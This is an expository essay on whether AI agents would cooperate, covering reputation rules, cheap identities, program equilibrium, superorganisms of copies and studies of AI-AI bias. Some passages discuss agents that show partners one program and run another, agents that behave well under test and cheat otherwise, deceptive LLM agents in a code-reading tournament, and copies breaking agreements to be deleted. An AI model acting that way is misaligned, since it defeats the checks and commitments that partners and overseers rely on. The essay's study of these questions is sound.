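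Under simple standing, both observers would have approved of Ann for helping, so each act of help removes a disagreement. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) proves that simple standing can be stable when players judge privately and make errors, but stern judging can't. Replacing the choice between good and bad with a graded score also helps, because a single misreading no longer has to ruin a reputation (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, 2023).

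### What shared records would favor

AI agents that share one public record come much closer to the conditions in which stern judging wins. If each agent keeps its own log instead, lenient rules should do better, however accurate the logs are. The theory supports both claims, but it doesn't establish which kind of record AI agents would have.

Shared facts may also not be enough, because two agents can read the same log and disagree about whether a refusal was justified. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, the usual assumption that reputations are public amounts to assuming that a central authority assigns them and the population accepts them. Such an authority would have great power over AI agents, much as the fair-wardens of Champagne had over merchants. Abūn ben Sadaqa, the accused Maghribi trader, kept a few associates, but if the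 authority wrongly condemned an AI agent, every other agent would immediately refuse to deal with it, and none would have an independent opinion to set against the error.

Strict judging doesn't require a long memory of offenses. Under stern judging, an agent with a bad reputation fully restores its standing by helping one good recipient. Pacheco and colleagues describe the rule as "implacable punishment" combined with "prompt forgiving". Santos and colleagues cite research on online markets which found that publishing a seller's detailed feedback history leads to no more cooperation than showing only the latest rating.

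Complete records would make lifetime bans possible, but such bans would be wasteful if agents still made mistakes. If honest agents accidentally fail to help in one round out of a hundred on average, a rule that permanently excludes an agent after one failure would exclude 63 percent of them within a hundred rounds. A population with that rule would lose most of its reliable partners, so the rule should do badly against one that lets agents recover from a failure.

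*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) distinguishes between observers failing to see an action and a player failing to learn a partner's reputation. If observers see only one action in ten, a cheat is caught a tenth as often but has to wait ten times as long for a good deed to restore a bad reputation, so patient players have about the same reason to behave well. But a partner who can't look up the cheat's reputation helps the cheat and loses by it. For AI agents, being able to look up every partner's reputation may therefore matter more than having a log of every action.

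### Cheap identities and discarded copies

A record can deter an agent only if the agent can't easily escape it. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) studied this problem on the early internet, where a user caught lying in one support group could join another under a new name. In their model, players meet at random and play the helping game with a benefit of 2 instead of 3. A public history records everything done under each name, but players can change names for free. Each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

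When players can't change their names, cooperation is nearly complete because they refuse to help anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. When they can change names freely, a cheat can return under a new name, and the others can't tell him from a real newcomer. Players can still cooperate if newcomers "pay their dues" by helping established players, who sometimes refuse to help them in return. Players who cheat and change names then lose more as newcomers than they gain by cheating.

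Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than this one. If α is less than 0.3, the best average score as mistakes become rare is

1 − α/(2 − α),

where 1 is the score with full cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the result is about 0.95. The average loss is small, but newcomers bear the cost, and most of them have done nothing wrong. So free name changes make it pay to treat honest strangers badly, and even a perfect history of every name wouldn't prevent it.

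This theorem applies directly to any AI agents that fit its assumptions, and the problem could be worse for agents that users can easily copy and delete. A copy that does one job and then disappears can't be punished later for cheating. By Nowak's first condition, a copy with less than a 1 in 3 chance of dealing with the same partner again has no reason to help for the sake of future dealings. Others could respond by attaching the reputation to the copy's lineage or its owner, so that the punishment falls on someone who is still around. An agent with several identities might also have them help one another. In each exchange the agent loses 1 point and gains 3, and all its identities build up good reputations.

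Charging for each new name would discourage cheats, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter the rich would keep out the poor. They prefer names that nobody can replace. A trusted intermediary checks a player's real identity and issues one name per person for each setting. Encryption can keep the intermediary from learning which name it has certified, much as someone can sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper without seeing the letter. This scheme restores full cooperation in their model and preserves privacy. For AI agents, though, someone would first have to decide what counts as one agent, because new names would again be easy to get if every copy could claim its own.

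### Who gains nothing from better records

More accurate records don't directly benefit a being that can't return help or affect anyone's reputation. An agent that refuses to help such a being saves 1 point, and even a perfect record of the refusal changes nothing unless somebody who matters to the agent objects. Humans whose work AI agents no longer needed might still have some protection if they could report bad treatment and agents took the reports seriously, but animals and future people can't report anything.

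Reputation could protect the helpless if the rule counted them as good recipients. In the standard models, a player's reputation changes only when that player has a chance to help, so a being that never gets that chance can never lose a good reputation. Under stern judging, any agent that refused to help it would save 1 point but get a bad reputation and lose 3 points the next time it needed help itself. Agents would therefore help the helpless for the same reason they help each other, and anyone who kept helping the refusers would also lose their good reputation.

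Such a rule could therefore be stable within a population, but it would lower that population's average gain. Suppose one in ten requests for help comes from a being that can never help anyone. A population that meets every request gains an average of 1.7 points per request, while a population that ignores requests from those that can never help gains 1.8. If the two competed for resources, the second would grow about 6 percent faster in each round.

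## Does being able to inspect another agent's code reward honesty and fairness?

An agent's code could show even a new partner what the agent will do next, whereas its reputation is evidence of what it did before. People can't read each other's minds this way, but they can often guess what someone is like. Two theories from the 1980s hold that honest people prosper because of this.

### Characters that others can partly read

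In 1986 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that self-interested people do better if they become "constrained maximizers". Such people keep fair bargains with anyone who will do the same, even when cheating would gain them more, and do not cooperate with cheats. They benefit from this only if others can recognize them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes people as at least "translucent", since we often predict correctly what others will do. It adds that firms and countries may be easier to read, because they may have to deliberate in public.

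The helping game gives an idea of how much transparency honest people need. Suppose two of them recognize each other with probability *r* and then help each other, and that an honest person mistakes a cheat for an honest partner with probability *e*. If honest people make up a share *x* of the population, they earn 2*rx* − *e*(1 − *x*) on average and cheats earn 3*ex*. Honesty is more profitable if

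*r*/*e* > 1 + 1/(2*x*).

When half the population is honest, honest people do better than cheats only if they are more than twice as likely to recognize each other as to fall for a cheat. When one person in ten is honest, they must be more than six times as likely. If reading code reduced *e*, the chance of falling for a cheat, to zero, honest agents would do better than cheats however rare they were.

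The economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions let others predict how a person will behave. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) points out that being known to blush is a great advantage in situations that require trust. Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* extends the idea to guilt and anger. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) explains that guilt stops people from cheating when cheating would benefit them, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. Because these emotions are hard to fake, others seek out partners who feel guilt and avoid cheating those who get angry.

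If Frank is right, good motives can bring success, just as good conduct can. A merchant who would return a passing traveler's overpayment would get more business because his regular customers can tell that he is honest.

Collins doubts that the signals are so reliable, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. Cheats may fail mainly because people find them out and tell others, which would make reputation more important than the signals. *Emotions as strategic signals* interprets Frank's theory as a version of Gauthier's and describes the criticism of Gauthier as devastating. One common objection is that someone who benefits from being the kind of person who keeps bargains may still gain by breaking one after the other side has delivered. This is less of a problem for software, because a designer can choose an agent's rule once and the agent then follows it without reconsidering.

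Frank also expected honest people and cheats to coexist. If everyone is honest, nobody bothers to look for cheats, so a cheat does well. The same could happen among agents that can inspect each other's code. If inspecting a partner lowers an agent's score by 0.1 points and prevents a loss of 1 point to a cheat, inspection is worthwhile only while more than one partner in ten is a cheat.

Inspection may become easy, though. Bostrom notes that professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches. He expects direct audits among digital minds, which would let an agent easily prove a good quality it really had, while faking one would still be hard. An honest newcomer could then show its code instead of accepting worse treatment until it earned trust, as newcomers must when anyone can change names freely.

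### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what happens when inspection is perfect. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Each player submits a program, and the programs read each other and choose moves. In the helping game, a player could submit this one:

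*If the other program is identical to mine, help. Otherwise, refuse.*

If both players submit this program, both programs help and each player earns 2. A player who submits anything else gets no help and earns at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls a set of programs a program equilibrium if no player gains by switching. The players cooperate in a single round, with no future dealings or reputations at stake.

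Mutual refusal is also a program equilibrium, but it no longer resists invasion. A lone copy of Tennenholtz's program among refusers earns 0, the same as the refusers, and two copies that meet earn 2, so the program can spread from a small number of copies.

The program's weakness is that it helps only exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to the code would make the original refuse to help the edited version, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call such a program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), and compare a world full of them to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

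The larger clique would win whatever its merits. If 60 percent of players use one version and 40 percent use another, and players meet at random, members of the larger clique earn 1.2 on average and members of the smaller one earn 0.8. Both groups are perfectly honest with their own members but refuse strangers who would have been equally good partners. This kind of inspection rewards reliability but not equal concern for strangers.

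### Proof and simulation

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could cooperate with any suitable partner, however that partner was written. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If its logic is sound, no other program can exploit it.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. They nevertheless help each other, for the following reason.

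1. Suppose a proof exists that both programs help. Each program would find the proof and would therefore help.
2. So if the statement "both help" is provable, it is true. The logical system that the programs use can itself prove this from their code.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, covers exactly this situation. If a system can prove that a statement is true if provable, then it can prove the statement.
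4. So a proof that both help really does exist, and each program finds it.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and, within certain limits, even use different logical systems. Honest agents with different code can therefore recognize each other, which CliqueBots can't do. Real programs can't search forever, but the result also holds for programs that only search for proofs up to a certain length, as long as that limit is high enough.

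The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld found a simpler method, described in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). His program usually simulates its opponent and copies what it does, but occasionally helps without running the simulation. If two programs always simulated each other, each simulation would contain another and the process would never end. If they skip the simulation 5 percent of the time, the chain ends after about 20 programs on average. The last program helps and each earlier one copies that choice, so two such programs always help each other. Against a program that always refuses to help, Oesterheld's program loses only 0.05 points on average.

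In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note that simulation treats two programs the same if they act the same. With more than two players, however, programs that rely on simulation can reach the full range of possible agreements only if they share a source of random numbers.

### Unconditional kindness

Barasz and colleagues consider it a flaw that FairBot helps programs that help everybody, since it earns 2 from them when it could take 3. Their improved program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its partner would refuse to help a program that always refuses. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but exploits programs that always help. The philosopher Peter Danielson had earlier built a program that did the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it did as well as a version of Gauthier's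 constrained maximizer against several opponents, and better against unconditional helpers.

Giving strangers the benefit of the doubt can also backfire. Suppose a suspicious program helps only if it can prove its partner will help, and a trusting program helps unless it can prove its partner will refuse. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when the two meet, the trusting program helps and the suspicious one refuses. Swapping "help" and "refuse" throughout one program produces the other, so they must make opposite moves. The suspicious program never helps a partner that refuses it, so it must be the one that refuses. In the helping game, it earns 3 and the trusting program loses 1.

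Even given these results, an agent could be generous in some ways without inviting exploitation. It could help animals or people who have nothing to offer and still refuse to cooperate with any capable agent that refused to cooperate with it. PrudentBot would have no reason to exploit such an agent or to reward its generosity.

### Unfair deals

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a general result about which agreements programs can sustain. A player's threat point is the lowest score the others can hold them to, however well they respond. Any achievable set of scores that gives every player at least their threat point is the result of some program equilibrium. The programs carry out the agreed moves if everyone has submitted the right code, and punish anyone who hasn't.

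In the helping game, each player's threat point is 0, because a player whose partner refuses does best by refusing too. Equal help is therefore only one of many stable deals. In the deals below, the weaker side always helps and the stronger side helps only some of the time.

| How often the stronger side helps | Stronger side earns | Weaker side earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 2 | 4 |
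| 70 percent | 2.3 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 percent | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

A program could demand help every time, give help 40 percent of the time, and refuse to help at all unless the other side agrees. The weaker side would earn 0.2 by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so it does better to accept. Both programs would be honest, since each does what its code shows, but the stronger one would earn thirteen times as much. The deal also wastes 30 percent of what the two could have earned together.

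Inspection can help the weaker side too, because its refusal to accept a bad deal becomes equally credible. In a population of fair programs, which accept only equal help, and compliant ones, which accept anything better than 0, both types earn about 2. A rare demanding program earns 2.6 from each compliant partner and nothing from a fair one, so demanding programs spread only if more than about 77 percent of the population is compliant. Fairness can win as long as enough agents refuse bad terms and have other partners. If an agent has only one possible partner and its own code shows that it would accept 0.2, it can expect an offer of 0.2.

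### Threats and cartels

Credible threats can leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. Suppose each player can also give up 1 point to make the other lose 2. One program never helps, and attacks anyone who doesn't help it. Its victim loses 1 point by helping and 2 by refusing, so helping is better, and the attacker gains 3. A person might not carry out a threat if doing so would leave them worse off, but a partner who reads the program can see that it will attack if refused. If the threat works, the program never has to carry it out, as with anger in Frank's theory.

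The defense against threats is also a commitment, in this case never to give in. An attacker that reads this commitment in its target's code before making its own has nothing to gain by threatening the target. Inspection makes both promises and threats believable, so much depends on who commits first.

Readable commitments can also harm outsiders. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A shop that cuts its price gains no business if every rival instantly matches it, so all the shops do best to charge what a monopolist would, and customers pay more even though every shop keeps its promise.

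Bostrom describes a more hopeful use of commitments among digital minds. If a war broke out, rival coalitions might compete for members, and mind-scanning might let each member prove that it had joined permanently. Minds that cared about more than work could then secure lasting protection from the winning side. They would have to make the deal while their support was still useful, so the deal wouldn't protect minds with nothing to offer.

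### What inspection can miss

Complete transparency isn't always logically possible. If one program copies its partner's move and the other plays the opposite of its partner's move, no pair of moves satisfies both. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* concludes that the idea of complete transparency is inconsistent, but that partial transparency can still produce conditional cooperation.

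Duclaux and colleagues study partial transparency, where each program has only a belief about which program its opponent might be. They prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the helping game, this means both sides refuse to help. This would happen if agents could show their partners one program and run another. A partner would need evidence about the code actually running, which an honest file alone wouldn't provide.

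An agent that can tell a test from a real deal could behave well on every input its partner tries and cheat on the rest, so testing it is no substitute for reading its code.

It is hard to prove what a trained neural network will do, because its behavior comes from huge tables of numbers that are difficult to interpret. But it is easy to check whether two networks are identical. If agents can verify only that a partner is an exact copy, they can form cliques of copies but can't recognize honest strangers. An agent could also assess a stranger by simulating it, even without understanding how it works, but this requires access to the stranger and enough computing power.

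An agent's code also doesn't contain everything its partner needs to know. A Maghribi merchant, for example, couldn't have learned what price his pepper had fetched overseas by reading his agent's rules. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends program equilibrium to players with private information, using programs that commit conditionally to what they disclose as well as what they do.

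One-way inspection can be enough for two agents to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Hume in which one farmer's corn ripens today and his neighbor's tomorrow. Each needs the other's help, but the first to receive it would have no selfish reason to return it, so both lose their harvests. If the neighbor could read the first farmer's mind and see that he would return the favor, she could safely help him. In the helping game's terms, both would earn 2, while a farmer whose mind she couldn't read might get nothing.

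Inspection clearly rewards honesty in this case, but it also rewards hard bargaining. If the neighbor saw that the farmer would return her help only 40 percent of the time, she would still do slightly better by helping him, earning 0.2 while he earned 2.6. If both had to choose at the same time, one-sided inspection would be less useful, because the farmer would have no assurance that she would help.

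### Language models that read each other's programs

Language models can read and write programs, so researchers can use them to test some of this theory. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first asked models to read 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden, and 84 percent when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models are far more capable, so these scores probably understate what AI agents can now do.

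Agents based on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code, and after every ten-round game the agents saw the results and rewrote their programs. One type of agent was told only to maximize its score, a second to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third to use deception where it helped. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect colored coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's color.

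All three types generally scored highest against the cooperative agents, which lost a moderate number of points to exploitation. The deceptive agents tried tricks that the others rarely used, but didn't substantially outscore their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to calculate which types would spread in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, both a cooperative population and a deceptive one were stable. In the Coin Game, the agents that cared only about their score displaced both other types.

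Code-reading may explain only part of the cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first game and much less afterward, as the agents learned from past results instead. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple strategies like tit-for-tat, which need no access to code. The experiments also involved only two players at a time and a single underlying model. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study in which reinforcement-learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to converge on cooperation.

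*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret other agents' policies approximately, instead of the strict proofs that program equilibrium often relies on. This makes inspection more practical but loses the guarantee of a proof.

In their 2026 experiments, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much programs playing the prisoner's dilemma knew about each other. The players were fixed programs, not language models. With more transparency, equilibria could sustain more cooperation, and selection produced more of it. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always has this effect.

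### Does verification replace trust?

In Frank's theory, a conscience is profitable because people have few other ways to show that they will keep their word. An agent that could attach a readable commitment to each contract would win the same business without a conscience. It would also avoid the losses a conscience causes elsewhere, such as returning money to a traveler who never noticed the mistake. If inspection were easy and complete, competition would favor any agent, whatever its motives, that reliably kept its commitments to those able to check. Partners would no longer need to trust each other, and caring about honesty would bring no extra reward.

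An agent's general honesty matters more when a partner can check how it behaves in only some situations. The partner has to guess about the rest, so it would do better with an agent that is honest in general than with one that has only promised to behave well in specific situations. But generally honest agents would gain from this only if partners could tell the two kinds of agent apart, as Frank thinks people can when they see someone blush.

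## Would duplicable agents favor their own copies over everyone else?

An agent dealing with an exact copy of itself has little need to guess at its partner's character, because the two have the same code and often the same aims. Copies might therefore trust and help each other far more readily than they would a stranger, so agents that are excellent partners to their own copies could still be poor partners to everyone else.

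### Hamilton's rule

Kin selection, which favors helping relatives who carry the same genes, has an exact condition. In 1964 William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favors an animal that helps its kin at a cost to itself. According to Hamilton's rule, it does so when

*r* × *b* > *c*.

Here *c* is how many fewer offspring the helper has as a result of helping, and *b* is how many more the relative has. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same version of a gene as the helper from a shared ancestor.

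In the helping game, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, so selection favors helping when *r* is more than 1/3.

| Recipient | Relatedness (*r*) | *r* × 3 | Does selection favor helping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | 0.75 | No |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.375 | No |

Giving up 1 point to help a cousin is worthwhile only if the cousin gains more than 8. Exact copies should help each other whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. Each time one copy gives up 1 point so that another gains 3, their lineage gains 2 points overall.

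The analogy between genes and copied software is weak in several places. In Hamilton's rule, benefits are extra offspring, but a copy that earns more money isn't necessarily copied more, because a company usually decides what gets copied. Suppose two copies of one model negotiate a sale, one for the buyer and one for the seller. If the seller's agent gave the other copy a discount, the seller would soon switch to another model. Loyalty between copies would then reduce the number of copies in the lineage.

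Identical code also doesn't guarantee shared aims. If a program tries to maximize its own score, copying it produces two programs with competing goals. Animals care about their kin because selection favored that feeling over many generations, and copying an agent doesn't create it. A one-line edit could also turn a loyal copy into a rival while leaving 99.9 percent of the program unchanged. Hamilton's argument depends on whether two agents share the part of the program that makes them help.

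Relatedness is also relative to the rest of the population, so favoring copies gives a lineage an advantage only when other lineages are present. If every agent were a copy of the same program, helping another agent wouldn't make that program any more common.

### Shulman's superorganisms

In 2010 Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition among uploads would favor extreme loyalty to the group. He expected superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, to outcompete uploads that cared mainly about their own survival.

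Much of a superorganism's advantage would come from deleting copies freely, which would be harder with uploads that feared deletion and tried to escape. People work much better when they are rested and interested. A superorganism could save an upload in that state, start a copy from it for each short job, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the superorganism could save a new version after the upload had learned what it needed, then split the rest of the work into short pieces.

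Superorganisms could also improve themselves by experiment. They could teach a million copies in different ways, or alter their software to imitate the effects of drugs and surgery, then keep the best copy and delete the rest. Most alterations would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. A group that couldn't delete its failures would find such research too expensive.

Loyalty would be unusually easy to check as well. The group could put copies of one saved version through staged situations and psychological tests, and inspect their software. Every later copy of that version would start with the same motives. Experience might change those motives, so members would agree to be deleted after a limited period, and fresh copies would replace them.

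Copies that trusted each other this much could cooperate in ways that other groups need courts to enforce. A lineage that had trained itself to a high standard could limit how many copies it made to keep the price of its work up. Cartels also restrict supply, but their members are always tempted to undercut each other. Shulman suggests that copies could also staff the inspection teams that enforce treaties.

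In his most alarming example, either of two powers could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. For ordinary individuals, a 90 percent chance of death is a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism would regard the loss as routine, because once it had captured enough hardware, it could replace the dead with copies in three to four doublings.

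Since competition would hold wages close to the cost of hardware, even a modest gain in productivity could let superorganisms price everyone else out of the market. A country could ban them, but a rival that allowed them might grow fast enough to overpower it. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would predominate unless something like Bostrom's singleton prevented it. He also thought they would make a singleton easier to build, because identical, regularly replaced copies could staff an entire army and police force. Such a force could protect a liberal constitution or keep a totalitarian government in power permanently.

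### Hanson's reply

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson agreed that coordination can bring huge gains but doubted that it requires shared values. Under ordinary property rights, farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and more efficient farmers displaced less efficient ones. Uploads could also agree, before making a copy, that it would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. Selection would favor uploads that accepted such deals peacefully, but accepting them requires much less than devotion to a superorganism.

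A superorganism would need property rights in any case, to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving its members. Hanson argued that once those rights existed, the superorganism could apply them among its own copies too with little extra effort.

He also thought it would take a lot of resources to keep values shared. To him, Shulman seemed to treat values as a small file that any number of minds could easily store. But values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, and when parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may drift apart too. Detecting and correcting that drift could take a lot of work. Examples from species and organizations seem to support this, since values are more closely aligned within a brain than within a family, and within a firm than within a nation.

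Resetting copies would prevent drift but also erase what they had learned. If one copy became an excellent tax lawyer and another an excellent surgeon, it might be impossible to combine their skills in one mind. A lineage that ran only one version would have to choose the one that was best on average, and specialists could beat it at every task. Hanson still expected workers in the same trade to be copies of one highly trained upload and to coordinate somewhat better as a result, but he saw no reason for this to produce groups the size of a civilization.

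A commenter on Hanson's post added that sharing values isn't enough to make copies sacrifice for each other. They won't if they all believe that the individual comes first.

Current AI supports part of each side's case. Companies start a fresh copy of a language model for each conversation and stop running it afterward, so they already get some of the gains from disposable workers without any loyalty among the copies. It is also easy to check that two copies are identical, which makes it easier to keep their values uniform as long as they don't learn. Hanson's objection is strongest for agents that learn on the job. However, a copy that agreed to be deleted on Friday has nothing to lose that day by breaking the agreement, so his contracts need someone to enforce them, which loyal copies would not require.

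### A contest between partial and impartial agents

Whether partiality toward copies wins depends heavily on how other agents respond. This contest is a simple illustration based on the helping game, not a published model. Agents meet at random. Members of a partial lineage help each other and refuse to help anyone else. The impartial agents come from many lineages and apply the same rule to all of them.

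Suppose the partial lineage makes up 10 percent of the population and everyone else helps unconditionally. A partial agent earns 2 when it meets a member of its own lineage, a tenth of the time, and 3 when it meets a helper, for an average of 0.2 + 2.7 = 2.9. A helper earns 2 when it meets another helper and loses 1 when it meets a partial agent, for an average of 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7. The lineage's lead widens as it grows because the helpers are exploited more often.

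Now suppose the impartial agents refuse to help anyone who refuses others without good reason. They are still impartial, because they apply this rule to every lineage. The partial agents then earn points only from each other.

| Population | A partial agent earns | An impartial agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| One partial lineage (10 percent) among unconditional helpers | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| One partial lineage (10 percent) among impartial agents who refuse refusers | 0.2 | 1.8 |
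| Ten partial lineages (5 percent each) and an impartial half who refuse refusers | 0.1 | 1.0 |

In the last case, half of all agents are partial, but they belong to ten separate lineages that refuse to deal with each other. If any one of these lineages gave up its partiality and joined the impartial agents, the impartial group would make up 55 percent of the population, and the lineage's members would earn 1.1 instead of 0.1. In Hume's account, the rules of justice spread in much the same way, as families and then whole societies found it useful to deal with each other.

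This result depends on the impartial agents recognizing how their partners treat others. Suppose they recognize a partial agent only some of the time and help it otherwise, but never wrongly refuse each other. If the lineage makes up a share *x* of the population, the impartial agents do better only if their rate of recognition is above

(1 + 2*x*) / (3 − 2*x*).

| Partial lineage's share of the population | Recognition needed |
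|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 33 percent |
| 10 percent | 43 percent |
| 25 percent | 60 percent |
| 40 percent | 82 percent |
| 50 percent | 100 percent |

When a lineage makes up more than half of the population, no amount of recognition is enough, for the same reason that the larger of two cliques of programs wins when each helps only exact copies. The lineage could raise its earnings to 2 by cooperating with the rest, but they would also earn 2 and it would lose its lead. It would therefore cooperate if it wanted wealth, but not if it wanted to dominate. This matters for AI because one popular model could easily have more than half of a market, whereas no human family has ever made up half of humanity.

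Partiality can also survive when others can't detect it. Suppose a lineage makes up 10 percent of the population. Its members treat everybody fairly when others can find out, but help only their own in the one meeting in ten that nobody can trace. They earn 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 2.09 on average, while agents who are always impartial earn 1.97. Good records would shrink this advantage by making more meetings traceable.

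Even where the impartial agents win, the rule that defeats partial lineages gives them no reason to help those who cannot repay.

### Is loyalty to copies a form of impartiality?

A copy that accepts deletion for the good of its lineage may be acting on a broad idea of its own survival, not out of selflessness. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that Relation R, rather than personal identity, is what matters in survival. Relation R consists of direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, and overlapping chains of those connections over time, as long as they have the right kind of cause. If Parfit is right, an upload replaced by a copy made the night before loses little more than a day's memories.

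Many philosophers find something like this plausible. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But the question covers only a person's successors. Two copies of the same original are each continuous with the original, but neither will remember what the other does next. Someone could therefore care about her successors as she cares about herself, but care much less about her fellow copies.

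Even so, she would have a selfish reason to make her successors care about each other. Shulman points out that if she makes two copies and values them equally, her wishes are best served when each copy values the other as much as itself. Self-interest could therefore lead an original who never cared about anyone else to create a closely united lineage.

Impartiality would extend the same concern to strangers. If there were only enough hardware for one more agent, a loyal member would choose a copy even if a stranger would benefit more. Shulman also imagines uploads with other motives, such as a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects, and a consequentialist who would make way for any upload that would do more good. All three would accept deletion if their lineage asked for it, but only the consequentialist would also accept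 it for a stranger.

Parfit thought his view should bring people closer to others, because it makes the boundary between one life and another less important. A lineage could instead extend that boundary to include its copies but still exclude everyone else. By the three yardsticks, this would be a small improvement at most. The members of a superorganism might be perfectly honest with each other and still attack their neighbors, as in Shulman's example of war. The superorganism wouldn't necessarily be kind to its weaker members either, since it would delete any copy damaged by an experiment.

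### Do language models favor AI-written work?

Nobody has yet bred AI agents for loyalty to their copies, but researchers have tested whether language models favor work by themselves or by other models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of texts about the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would choose. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because many models tend to pick the first option. People judged some of the pairs without knowing who had written each text.

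| Item described by GPT-4 | Models chose the AI-written version | People chose the AI-written version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89 percent | 36 percent |
| Scientific papers | 78 percent | 61 percent |
| Films | 70 percent | 58 percent |

The gap was usually smaller for text by the older GPT-3.5, and for films it disappeared. The human side of the comparison is also limited, with only 13 people, six for each kind of item, and they were research assistants rather than real customers. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) respond to the possible objection that the human texts were simply poor. They argue that professionals often write product descriptions and that academics put a lot of effort into their abstracts.

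If shoppers left such choices to their AI assistants, a seller who wrote her own product descriptions would win only about one comparison in nine against descriptions written by GPT-4. People would then have to pay for AI writing help just to be considered, a cost Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". This effect doesn't depend on the models identifying who wrote a text or on any hostility toward humans.

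### Do they favor their own family?

A taste for AI writing in general would disadvantage humans, but it wouldn't favor one lineage over another. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the same data to separate this general taste from a model's preference for its own texts. The five models that wrote the texts also chose among them, so Żatuchin could test whether each model chose its own texts more often than expected, given how attractive those texts were to all five models and how much that model liked AI writing in general.

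The difference was 1.9 percentage points, and 17 of the 120 possible ways of matching choosers to writers produced a difference at least as large. The test would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. Meanwhile, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a business interest in the answer, but anyone can check the figures against public data.

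The self-preference found in earlier studies also turns out to be smaller on closer inspection. Many of these studies had a model compare its own answer with another model's. A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so careful researchers look only at cases where its answer was worse. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that got a question wrong probably can't judge other answers to it very well either, and may choose its own bad answer by accident.

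They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model, and the judge usually still voted for it. Only 51 percent of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and uncertainty accounted for about nine tenths of the apparent self-preference on average. Some favoritism remained. Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, had seemed to favor its own worse answers 43.5 percent of the time on one benchmark, and it still chose them 22.9 percentage points more often than other models' equally bad answers.

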